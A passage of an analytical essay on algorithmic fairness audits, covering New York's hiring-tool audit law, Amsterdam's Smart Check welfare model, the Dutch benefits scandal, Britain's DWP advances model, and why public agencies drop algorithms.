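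The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law also does not require the employer to show that the tool predicts job performance.

The required categories also leave out age and disability. *Null Compliance (2024)*, a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias was about age. In that case, a tutoring company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 over a system that automatically screened out older applicants. An audit of that system could have met New York's requirements without comparing results by age.

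*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude data from some periods, as long as they disclose the exclusion.

For tools that give scores, the city's rules define a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median. An employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 3% ÷ 7%, or about 0.43.

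Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found problems of this kind when they examined all 116 audits they knew of from the law's first 16 months. Most of the reported results did not suggest a violation of the four-fifths rule. But many applicants do not state their race or sex, and *Auditing the Audits* shows that the missing data could often hide a violation.

In an invented example, an auditor knows the sex of 1,000 applicants. The tool selected 50 of the 500 men and 45 of the 500 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. The tool also selected 20 of another 250 applicants who did not state their sex. If that group was made up of 100 men, 15 of whom were selected, and 150 women, 5 of whom were selected, the ratio for all 1,250 applicants is 0.71.

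The public may not hear about these gaps. The ACLU of Florida quotes news coverage saying the law makes employers "prove their AI hiring software isn't sexist or racist".

### Nine low ratios out of 386

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that, of 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit, 13 that had posted a notice to applicants, and only 11 that had posted both.

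The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that admitted to relying on it would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, which the study calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

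The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. The tools may be that good, or employers may have withheld audits with lower ratios. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. Several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Before the students began searching, one employer in New York took down an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups.

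Employers had a reason to keep bad results private. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.65 could help applicants sue or draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates workplace discrimination. An employer's lawyers might reasonably consider the fine the smaller risk, especially if nobody was likely to impose it.

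The published numbers also left out some of the people most likely to be overlooked. The rules let auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups can be very unstable. A fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. Excluding them is statistically sensible, but the audits then don't show how the tools treat those applicants.

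The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, city officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The city relied on complaints, but when the state's auditors called its hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Applicants could also have used such a line to describe what had happened to them.

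The journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless". That seems a little harsh, since one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York because of the law. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's main benefit may be to make employers consider what their software does. But nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination.

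### An atrocity with equal error rates

Better enforcement would not help with a system that nobody should use. *A Mulching Proposal*, a 2019 satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, describes a fictional company that uses an algorithm to choose elderly people to grind into nutritious slurry. The paper assesses the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, finds that it selects people unequally by race and gender, and corrects the disparity. The company also gives the victims explanations and a chance to appeal. After these changes, the system does well on every check, although it still kills people for food.

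The satire works because everyone agrees that the killing is wrong. It shows that comparing groups cannot establish that a system should exist, but it doesn't show that the comparison is useless in ordinary cases. If an employer has a good reason to rank applicants, it is worth knowing whether the ranking disadvantages women.

Jailing people before trial because of a risk score is a harder case, since many people think it is sometimes justified. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible for their choices. Defendants might also be unable to understand or challenge their scores. He argues that the focus on racial disparities has crowded out these objections, though he does not claim they are decisive.

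Some quantitative work does address whether detention is worth it. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a certain crime and spending a certain time in jail. If people think a month in jail is half as bad as being seriously assaulted, and a defendant's suffering counts as much as a victim's, then jailing someone for a month prevents at least as much harm as it causes only if it has at least a 50% chance of preventing such an assault. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even short spells in jail do so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention, and equalising the tools' false positive rates would not change that.

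Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, worry about audits that start after somebody has already chosen what a system is for. They use the term "bias laundering" for when a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They don't mean that auditors are dishonest. In their main example, the health algorithm, a competent technical audit could have missed the choice of target.

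One could object that auditors are not legislators and should not decide whether a city jails people before trial. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree, but think an audit should at least record who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. That seems a modest request, and such a record would have been useful in the health case.

### Can an algorithm be fair at all?

Narayanan goes further and suggests that calling an algorithm fair is "effectively a category error". In his account, the claim might describe the algorithm's statistical properties, but he thinks those are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Or it might describe the whole decision-making process, including the officials who use the algorithm and the rules they follow. In that case, nobody can establish it by examining the algorithm alone.

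When Kentucky judges began using risk scores to set bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own decisions had been. But judges in mostly white rural counties began releasing more people, while judges in racially mixed cities changed their decisions less. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An audit of the scores could not have revealed the statewide disparity, because it came from how different judges used them.

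"Category error" still seems too strong. A car's safety depends on the whole car and its driver, but a mechanic can sensibly say that its brakes are unsafe. In the health case, a fault in the score had a fairly direct effect on who qualified for extra care. So an algorithm's statistics can sometimes show that a system is unfair, even though favorable statistics cannot show that it is fair. Narayanan allows for this, since he and his textbook co-authors treat fairness metrics as diagnostics that can alert people to a problem, but oppose treating them as constraints to satisfy.

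Narayanan also thinks some disputes about fairness belong in politics. A 2016 investigation found that white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. A fairness metric can measure the gap, but somebody has to decide how much Amazon should spend to offset the effects of the country's history of segregation. Narayanan thinks researchers should try to persuade the public about such questions instead of presenting their answers as technical.

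### When the metric becomes a constraint

An employer that cares only about passing a test can do so easily. The employer with a ratio of 0.70 could reach 0.80 by selecting four more women. It could also reach 0.80 by rejecting eight of the men it had selected, which wouldn't help any women.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) examines what happens when engineers build a metric into a system as a constraint. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper focuses on a method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that adjusts a finished model to equalise error rates across groups. The method can give each group its own threshold, and if that isn't enough, it makes some decisions partly at random.

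A simplified example shows what randomness can do. A medical tool finds 90 of every 100 sick people in group A but only 70 of every 100 in group B. In both groups, it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The engineers have no data that would improve it for group B. They can still equalise the error rates by ignoring the scores of a random quarter of group A and flagging one in ten of those people by lottery:

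Sick people found in group A = (0.75 × 90%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 70%

Healthy people flagged in group A = (0.75 × 10%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 10%

The tool now satisfies the constraint perfectly. For every 100 sick people in group A, 20 more go untreated, and nobody in group B is better off. Philosophers use cases like this to make the levelling-down objection to equality. The objection has less force when people compete for a fixed number of places, as with job interviews, because a place that one person loses can go to someone else.

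A constraint can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in two groups but harder to detect in one, because more of its members have no symptoms. The treatment has severe side effects. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are sick. The tool flags all 100 sick people in the first group, 60 in the second, and no healthy people in either. Demographic parity would require it to flag 40 more people in the second group. The tool cannot distinguish the 40 sick people it missed from the 900 healthy ones, so it would have to choose at random. On average, about two of the extra 40 people would be sick, and the other 38 would be healthy people who suffer the side effects without needing treatment.

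Constraints can work well when people know how the unfairness arose. If managers gave every woman an appraisal score five points too low, a model trained on those scores would undervalue female applicants by about the same amount, and lowering the threshold for women by five points would correct it. Real biases are seldom so uniform, but Weerts and colleagues' deliberately simple examples show why engineers need to find out what caused a disparity before they remove it. They cannot identify the cause from the metric alone.

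### Is a crude test better than none?

People who defend simple tests can accept nearly all of this. A law that required hiring tools to be fair would be very hard to enforce, because employers, workers and judges would disagree about what it meant. An inspector can check an impact ratio in an afternoon. Selection rates are also available as soon as the employer has made its choices, while evidence of job performance may take years to collect.

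*Null Compliance* supports part of this defence, suggesting that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio "even if that floor is fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". At present, an employer with a bad result has more reason to hide it than to fix it. A minimum would force the employer to change the tool or stop using it. The study also recommends covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all the audits in one public place.

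New York's experience is weak evidence against narrow, enforceable tests because the city never really had one. The ratio was precise, but the rule about which tools needed an audit was vague, and officials rarely checked compliance. A law could fix both problems without settling what fairness is.

Employers might treat the minimum as the whole of their duty. A minimum of 0.80 would encourage them to adjust their numbers in the ways Weerts and colleagues describe. It would also let the English test that accepts German stay on the market. Lawmakers could reduce this second problem by requiring some evidence that a tool predicts job performance, whatever its ratio. That would cost employers more and give inspectors more to argue about, but it would at least rule out choosing applicants by lottery.

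### When the federal government stopped asking

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. He argued in the order that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid being sued. The argument has some force when employers simply aim for a ratio, since the quickest way to get four more women selected is to choose them because they are women. But the doctrine lets an employer keep a practice it can justify, whatever the ratio.

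The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of that September to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money.

This was close to a natural experiment on why the four-fifths rule mattered to employers. A ratio of 0.70 was the same evidence in October 2025 as in March, but it was much less likely to lead to a federal investigation. The order should have made little difference to employers who checked their ratios because they found them informative, but many who checked mainly because of the EEOC would have lost interest. Researchers could look for this by counting the audits that employers published before and after the order, with Gerchick and colleagues' 116 as a starting point. Employers in New York would be an awkward group to study, though, because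 DLA Piper was warning them in January 2026 to expect tougher enforcement from the city.

The order could not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to the main federal statute on job discrimination in 1991, so workers could still sue under it. But a worker without the EEOC's help has to find a lawyer and get the employer's data, so a ratio that the employer has to publish may be more useful to her than before.

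In May 2025, a month after the order, a federal judge in California still let Derek Mobley pursue a disparate impact claim against the software company Workday on behalf of other job applicants aged 40 and over. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by age. New York bias audits do not have to report results by age.

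## What moves public agencies to change or drop an algorithm?

Amsterdam's city government built an algorithm called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It gave reporters several versions of the model and ran the reporters' tests on its own data, whereas some New York employers that paid for bias audits kept the results to themselves. The reporters, from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describe the case in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Few other cases show so clearly which evidence an agency ignored and which it acted on.

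### What Amsterdam meant by fair

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

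The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, but not on gender, nationality or age.

To test for bias, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications really did need investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

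| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants on the city's measure and 70% worse off on the false positive rate, but better off on the false discovery rate. The city's measure shows a smaller gap than the false positive rate because about 60% of non-Dutch applications in these data needed investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged.

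The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the rate mainly measured the model's efficiency. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, a reasonable aim given how intrusive they can be.

### "Everyone was against it"

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its members persuaded them to use fewer variables and leave out age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

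Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but the argument about the 3% was not emotional. The council's distrust also seems to have been fairly typical. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that benefit recipients fundamentally rejected AI in welfare decisions, and that a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly.

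The city went ahead and tested the model on recent applications in May 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, and the test had no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The team tried to correct the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among people whose applications had been fine. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. De Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

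But the council had asked the city to stop, not to equalize shares. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that the model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children.

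Numbers partly displaced other evidence in this case. City staff met the council three times and changed the model in response, but the decision to continue depended on a test that could address only one of the council's objections.

### Why the city stopped

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing them. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

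The extra investigations probably happened because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A gap of 22% or more between the sexes would then appear about one time in six even if the model treated them identically.

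In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. De Koning and others wanted more time, perhaps another year, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

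Smart Check comes close to showing that a number can legitimise a concern. The city carried on after the Participation Council warned about discrimination, but stopped twenty months after the council's letter, when it had figures showing discrimination. However, the model had also failed to beat the caseworkers, so the city had little to lose by dropping it. If the pilot had shown equal shares and better results, the city would presumably have kept scoring applicants, whatever the council thought about applicants' rights.

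The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always said that the existing system discriminated. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

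### Thirty-five thousand families

Dutch politicians had good reason to fear another biased welfare algorithm. In the childcare benefits scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center article. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The tax authority had used an algorithm to build risk profiles. The authority's demands for repayment pushed some families into poverty.

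In 2014 Dutch tax officials stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman concluded in August 2017 that the authority had treated them too harshly, and recommended compensation. It took persistent work by lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament before a parliamentary committee, in December 2020, called what had happened "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the next month.

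The committee relied largely on documents and on questioning officials and ministers in public. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority had also found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator could establish this by examining what information officials and their systems used, without comparing error rates.

If the tax authority had compared how often it wrongly suspected different groups, it might have found the problem much sooner. But a fairness metric would not have shown another part of the injustice, that officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake.

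### A court that did not need an error rate

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government then stopped using the system.

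The people who brought the SyRI case had no error rates for the system, because the government would not disclose how it calculated risk. The government lost partly because this secrecy kept the court from checking whether SyRI discriminated or whether its intrusion into people's privacy was justified. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped only after it found bias in its own figures.

### A ministry that assessed itself

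Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. If the model rates a request as high risk, a staff member decides whether to pay.

For some time, outsiders could not check DWP's claim that the model was fair. In *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the Public Law Project complained that DWP mentioned a fairness analysis without publishing it, and said only that the results "do not present any immediate concerns". The charity then used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and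 nationality.

Members of Parliament also criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias. DWP published the full assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. It compares how likely the model was to refer people in each group to staff, and how likely staff were to refuse the requests it referred. DWP counts each refusal as a correct referral.

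| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

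DWP borrowed the American four-fifths rule and called a disparity "notable" if the ratio fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. It considered a high referral rate acceptable if the referrals were also more often correct, as they were for the youngest group. The results for older people and non-UK nationals did not meet this standard, and DWP said it would retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model.

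The same figures look worse under Amsterdam's definition of fairness. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 UK nationals and staff refuse 10 of them. At the ratios in the table, it would refer about 45 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals, and staff would refuse 22. The model would therefore wrongly refer 10 UK nationals and 23 non-UK nationals per thousand. Whatever the starting numbers, the ratio between these two rates is at least 2.27 to 1, which is larger than the ratio Amsterdam found for non-Western applicants before it corrected its model.

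DWP reasonably answers that a referral does much less harm than a Dutch fraud investigation. Applicants whom the model referred and staff then approved typically got their money one day later. But this figure leaves out anyone staff refused by mistake. DWP would count such a refusal as a correct referral, so the mistake would improve the model's results.

DWP also could not test for bias by race or sex, because too few of the people it referred had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

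The financial case for the model has also weakened. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP would not say whether these savings exceeded the model's cost. Fraud on advances has fallen a great deal, but DWP attributes most of the fall to its other controls.

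The published assessment has since helped to reassure the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain. In August 2026 the IMA decided to take no further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA explains that DWP had shown it classified information and that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. It concluded that the EU citizens it protects were not at "any increased risk" of disadvantage.

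This is hard to reconcile with DWP's own figures. A model can refer more foreign nationals without using nationality as a factor. EU citizens may fare better than other foreign nationals, and the classified information may show this, but the public can't check it.

In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the rates by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). By November it was testing another model to choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

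Publication has therefore made some difference, since DWP agreed to retrain its model after finding the disparities. But Amsterdam dropped its model, Smart Check, over smaller known disparities than those DWP accepted. Smart Check was still a pilot and did no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. DWP's model was already in use and, by DWP's own estimate, was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud. DWP also wasn't dealing with the aftermath of a scandal like the Dutch one over childcare benefits.

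### Why officials want metrics

Officials have good reasons of their own for wanting numbers. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, wanted to check only the people who needed checking. DWP similarly argues that without a risk model it would have to demand evidence from every applicant before paying anyone. Officials who single some people out should want to know whether they are doing so fairly.

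Metrics can also reveal mistakes that no caseworker could see. Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the model with. DWP has staff review a random sample of low-risk requests alongside the high-risk ones, without telling them which are which. This lets DWP look for fraud that the model misses, and makes it harder for staff to refuse people simply because the model rated their requests high-risk.

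Officials also need to defend their decisions, as Porter would expect. Groot Wassink knew what his opponents would say if he continued with a biased pilot. DWP could point to its assessment when a watchdog asked questions. A fairness metric can therefore help an official stop a system or keep it, and the outcome may depend on who is likely to complain.

### What else stops a system

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned in advance. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. More than half of the systems were in policing and justice. The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so the counts for each factor add up to more than 61.

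| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Doubts about effectiveness were more than twice as common as official concern about privacy and fairness combined. Someone who wants an agency to drop a system may therefore have more success showing that it doesn't work than showing that it is unfair. But officials may find it easier to admit that a system was useless than to admit that it discriminated.

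Agencies did not always act quickly when their algorithms harmed people. Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly demanded repayments from thousands more. Both governments expected people to prove that they owed nothing. According to Redden and colleagues, both systems continued for years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that made the damage clear.

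*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of the study. Outside audits were often effective, and many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they restricted face recognition. Press coverage could also work quickly. Oregon decided to stop using a child-maltreatment prediction tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years.

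Legal action was slower. When an algorithm cut home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas, one of them asked the state to turn it off and go back to human assessors. The state abandoned it only three years later, after losing in court. In a similar case in Idaho, the claimants' legal team spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice, which few people whose care has just been cut could afford on their own.

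People can also produce numbers without the agency's help. When Missouri proposed a new algorithm for allocating home care, legal aid groups and researchers asked nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, then used the assessments to estimate what the algorithm would do. Like the activists who count feminicides, these groups and researchers were on the side of the people they counted.

After dropping an algorithm, most organisations in the study did not reconsider its earlier decisions, and few paid compensation. The Dutch government was an exception, paying €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefit fraud.

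### The systems nobody heard about

These studies are better evidence of how an agency can come to drop an algorithm than of what usually leads agencies to drop one. Redden and colleagues found many of their cases through the press, so it is not surprising that press criticism features in so many of them.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose governments use 1,000 algorithms, journalists criticise 100 of them, and governments drop 20% of the systems whether or not they were criticised. There would be 20 publicised cancellations and 180 quiet ones. If researchers find all 20 of the publicised cancellations but only 20 of the quiet ones, press criticism will appear in half of their cases, even though it had no effect.

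Johnson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including 16 systems that were still in use. But they chose cases with plenty of public information, and all 40 systems had faced campaigns. Their study therefore cannot show what happens when nobody campaigns, and the share of systems no longer in use (24 of 40) does not measure a campaigner's chance of success.

The reasons organisations give in public may also be incomplete. Groot Wassink talked about bias when he explained why he ended Smart Check, but he might have given the model another year if it had been catching more fraud. Johnson and colleagues suspect that money and shareholder pressure influenced some of the decisions they studied, and they suggest interviewing the people who made those decisions.

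A better study would start with a list of systems in use, made before anyone knew which would become notorious. Britain's public register of government algorithms may be starting to provide one. According to Trendall, it had 125 entries by April 2026, nearly all published since the start of 2025. Researchers could follow those systems for several years and see which ones agencies drop without being asked.

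## How can numbers be used without crowding out other evidence?

A public agency can receive many complaints about a model even when its error rates are acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to choose which claims to check, and stops a claimant's payments if she doesn't prove that she is entitled to them. To test for bias, the agency compares the model's false positive rate, the share of entitled claimants it flags, across groups.

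| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled, according to the agency | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Entitled but flagged | 1,000 | 275 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The second rate is 1.10 times the first, and the agency accepts ratios up to 1.25. Forty claimants born abroad have complained that the agency stopped their payments over a missing document, which each says they sent.

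The agency has recorded these forty people as not entitled, so the table leaves them out. If they are all telling the truth, the model flagged 315 of 5,040 entitled claimants born abroad, or 6.25%. That is 1.25 times the rate for the other group, so the agency would still pass its own test. But many people who lose money this way may never complain, and nobody can tell from the table how many there are. If two more entitled people stayed silent for each of the forty who complained, the rate is 7.7% and the ratio is 1.54.

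### A reason to look

Narayanan and his textbook co-authors, Barocas and Hardt, hold that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Similarly, a doctor looks for the cause of a fever and doesn't assume that a patient with a normal temperature is well.

Their chapter *Relative notions of fairness* explains why a good result proves little. If rude staff deterred a random half of the people born abroad from claiming, the agency would be treating that group worse. But the group's false positive rate would stay at about 5.5%, because the rate covers only people who still claim.

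A bad result doesn't show what to do either. A lender may make more mistakes about one group because it has poor information about them, in which case it should collect more. Or people in that group may have less secure jobs and default when they lose them. The lender can't predict those job losses, so more data won't close the gap. It could use a more lenient threshold for that group, at some cost to itself. If the gap is still very large, the chapter suggests that perhaps the lender should not use prediction to decide at all.

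At the benefits agency, treating the rates as diagnostics would stop engineers from responding to the complaints by simply raising the threshold for people born abroad. That change would lower the 5.5% figure without finding anyone's missing documents. However, the rule doesn't by itself start an investigation when the gap is acceptable, so the agency would also have to treat consistent complaints as a reason to investigate.

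A diagnostic is also easy to ignore, as the ethics workers found when they could measure problems but not fix them. The chapter acknowledges that asking for equal error rates can push institutions to invest in fairness. A regulator could keep some of that pressure without requiring a particular ratio by making an agency explain any large gap, much as US disparate impact law makes employers justify one. The textbook supports its rule with arguments and examples, but it doesn't compare institutions that follow the rule with those that use constraints.

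### A note that someone has to act on

Widder proposes "humble technical practices," in which people who produce numbers say what those numbers cannot establish. Scientific papers already have limitations sections, but these mostly cover flaws that a better study of the same kind could fix, such as a small sample. Widder also wants researchers to say what any quantitative study would miss and to direct their audience to other sources of knowledge about the problem, including people who have experienced it. He thinks this may be easier in talks and conversations than in print.

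The agency's statistician could write under her table, "These rates rely on our own records of who was entitled, and forty claimants say those records are wrong." The directors would then know which records to check. "The data may contain errors" would be equally true, but it applies to any table, and the directors would soon stop reading it.

Widder expects researchers to do little more than briefly mention these limits until the practice becomes routine. But routine can also turn a warning into a formality. Merry found that the qualifications attached to international indicators got lost as the figures spread, and a note under a table could easily be lost too.

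A note would be harder to ignore if it named the other evidence and someone had to respond to that evidence. For example, the agency could put the forty complaints on the same agenda as the error rates, invite a claimant to answer questions, and record in the minutes what the directors decided. The directors might still dismiss the complaints, but they would have to give a reason.

Widder doesn't report a trial of his proposal. A simple trial would show officials the same error rates with no note, a general note or a specific note, and count how many in each group asked to see the complaints.

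### When the data do not explain the gap

The agency's lawyers might want to claim more than the table shows, for instance that being born abroad does not cause anyone to lose benefits. Managers could use that causal claim to close the matter. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) use the term "causal authority" for the force that such an explanation carries in an institution. They worry about explanations that have more authority than their evidence justifies.

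They demonstrated the problem with a dataset on American adults that researchers often use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They applied three procedures for inferring from data which variables affect which others. Each produces a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

| Procedure | How it works | What it found about income |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Links all the variables, then removes links the data do not support | An arrow from sex, and further paths from sex through marital status, working hours and other variables |
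| GES | Adds and removes arrows to improve a score for fit and simplicity | An arrow from sex, but no path from race |
| FCI | Works like PC, but allows for causes missing from the data | A path from marital status, with sex, race and age unresolved |

Procedures like these can disagree because different causes can produce the same pattern in the data. If married people work longer hours, the correlation alone doesn't show whether marriage leads people to work more or people who work more are more likely to marry.

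An analyst who used only GES could correctly report that it found no path from race to income. By the time this reached a manager, it might have become "race does not affect income", which is a much stronger claim. The dataset records how long people spent in education, for example, but not whether they had access to good schools or whether employers discriminated against them.

The demonstration is fairly modest, since Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three diagrams are equally believable. Common sense could settle some of the disagreement, because a person's salary doesn't change her age, but it can't supply the missing information about schools and employers.

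Their proposal, causal humility, has four requirements:

1. Analysts disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change their conclusion.
2. The conclusion stays open to challenge when reasonable causal accounts disagree.
3. Everyone accepts "unresolved" as a legitimate result.
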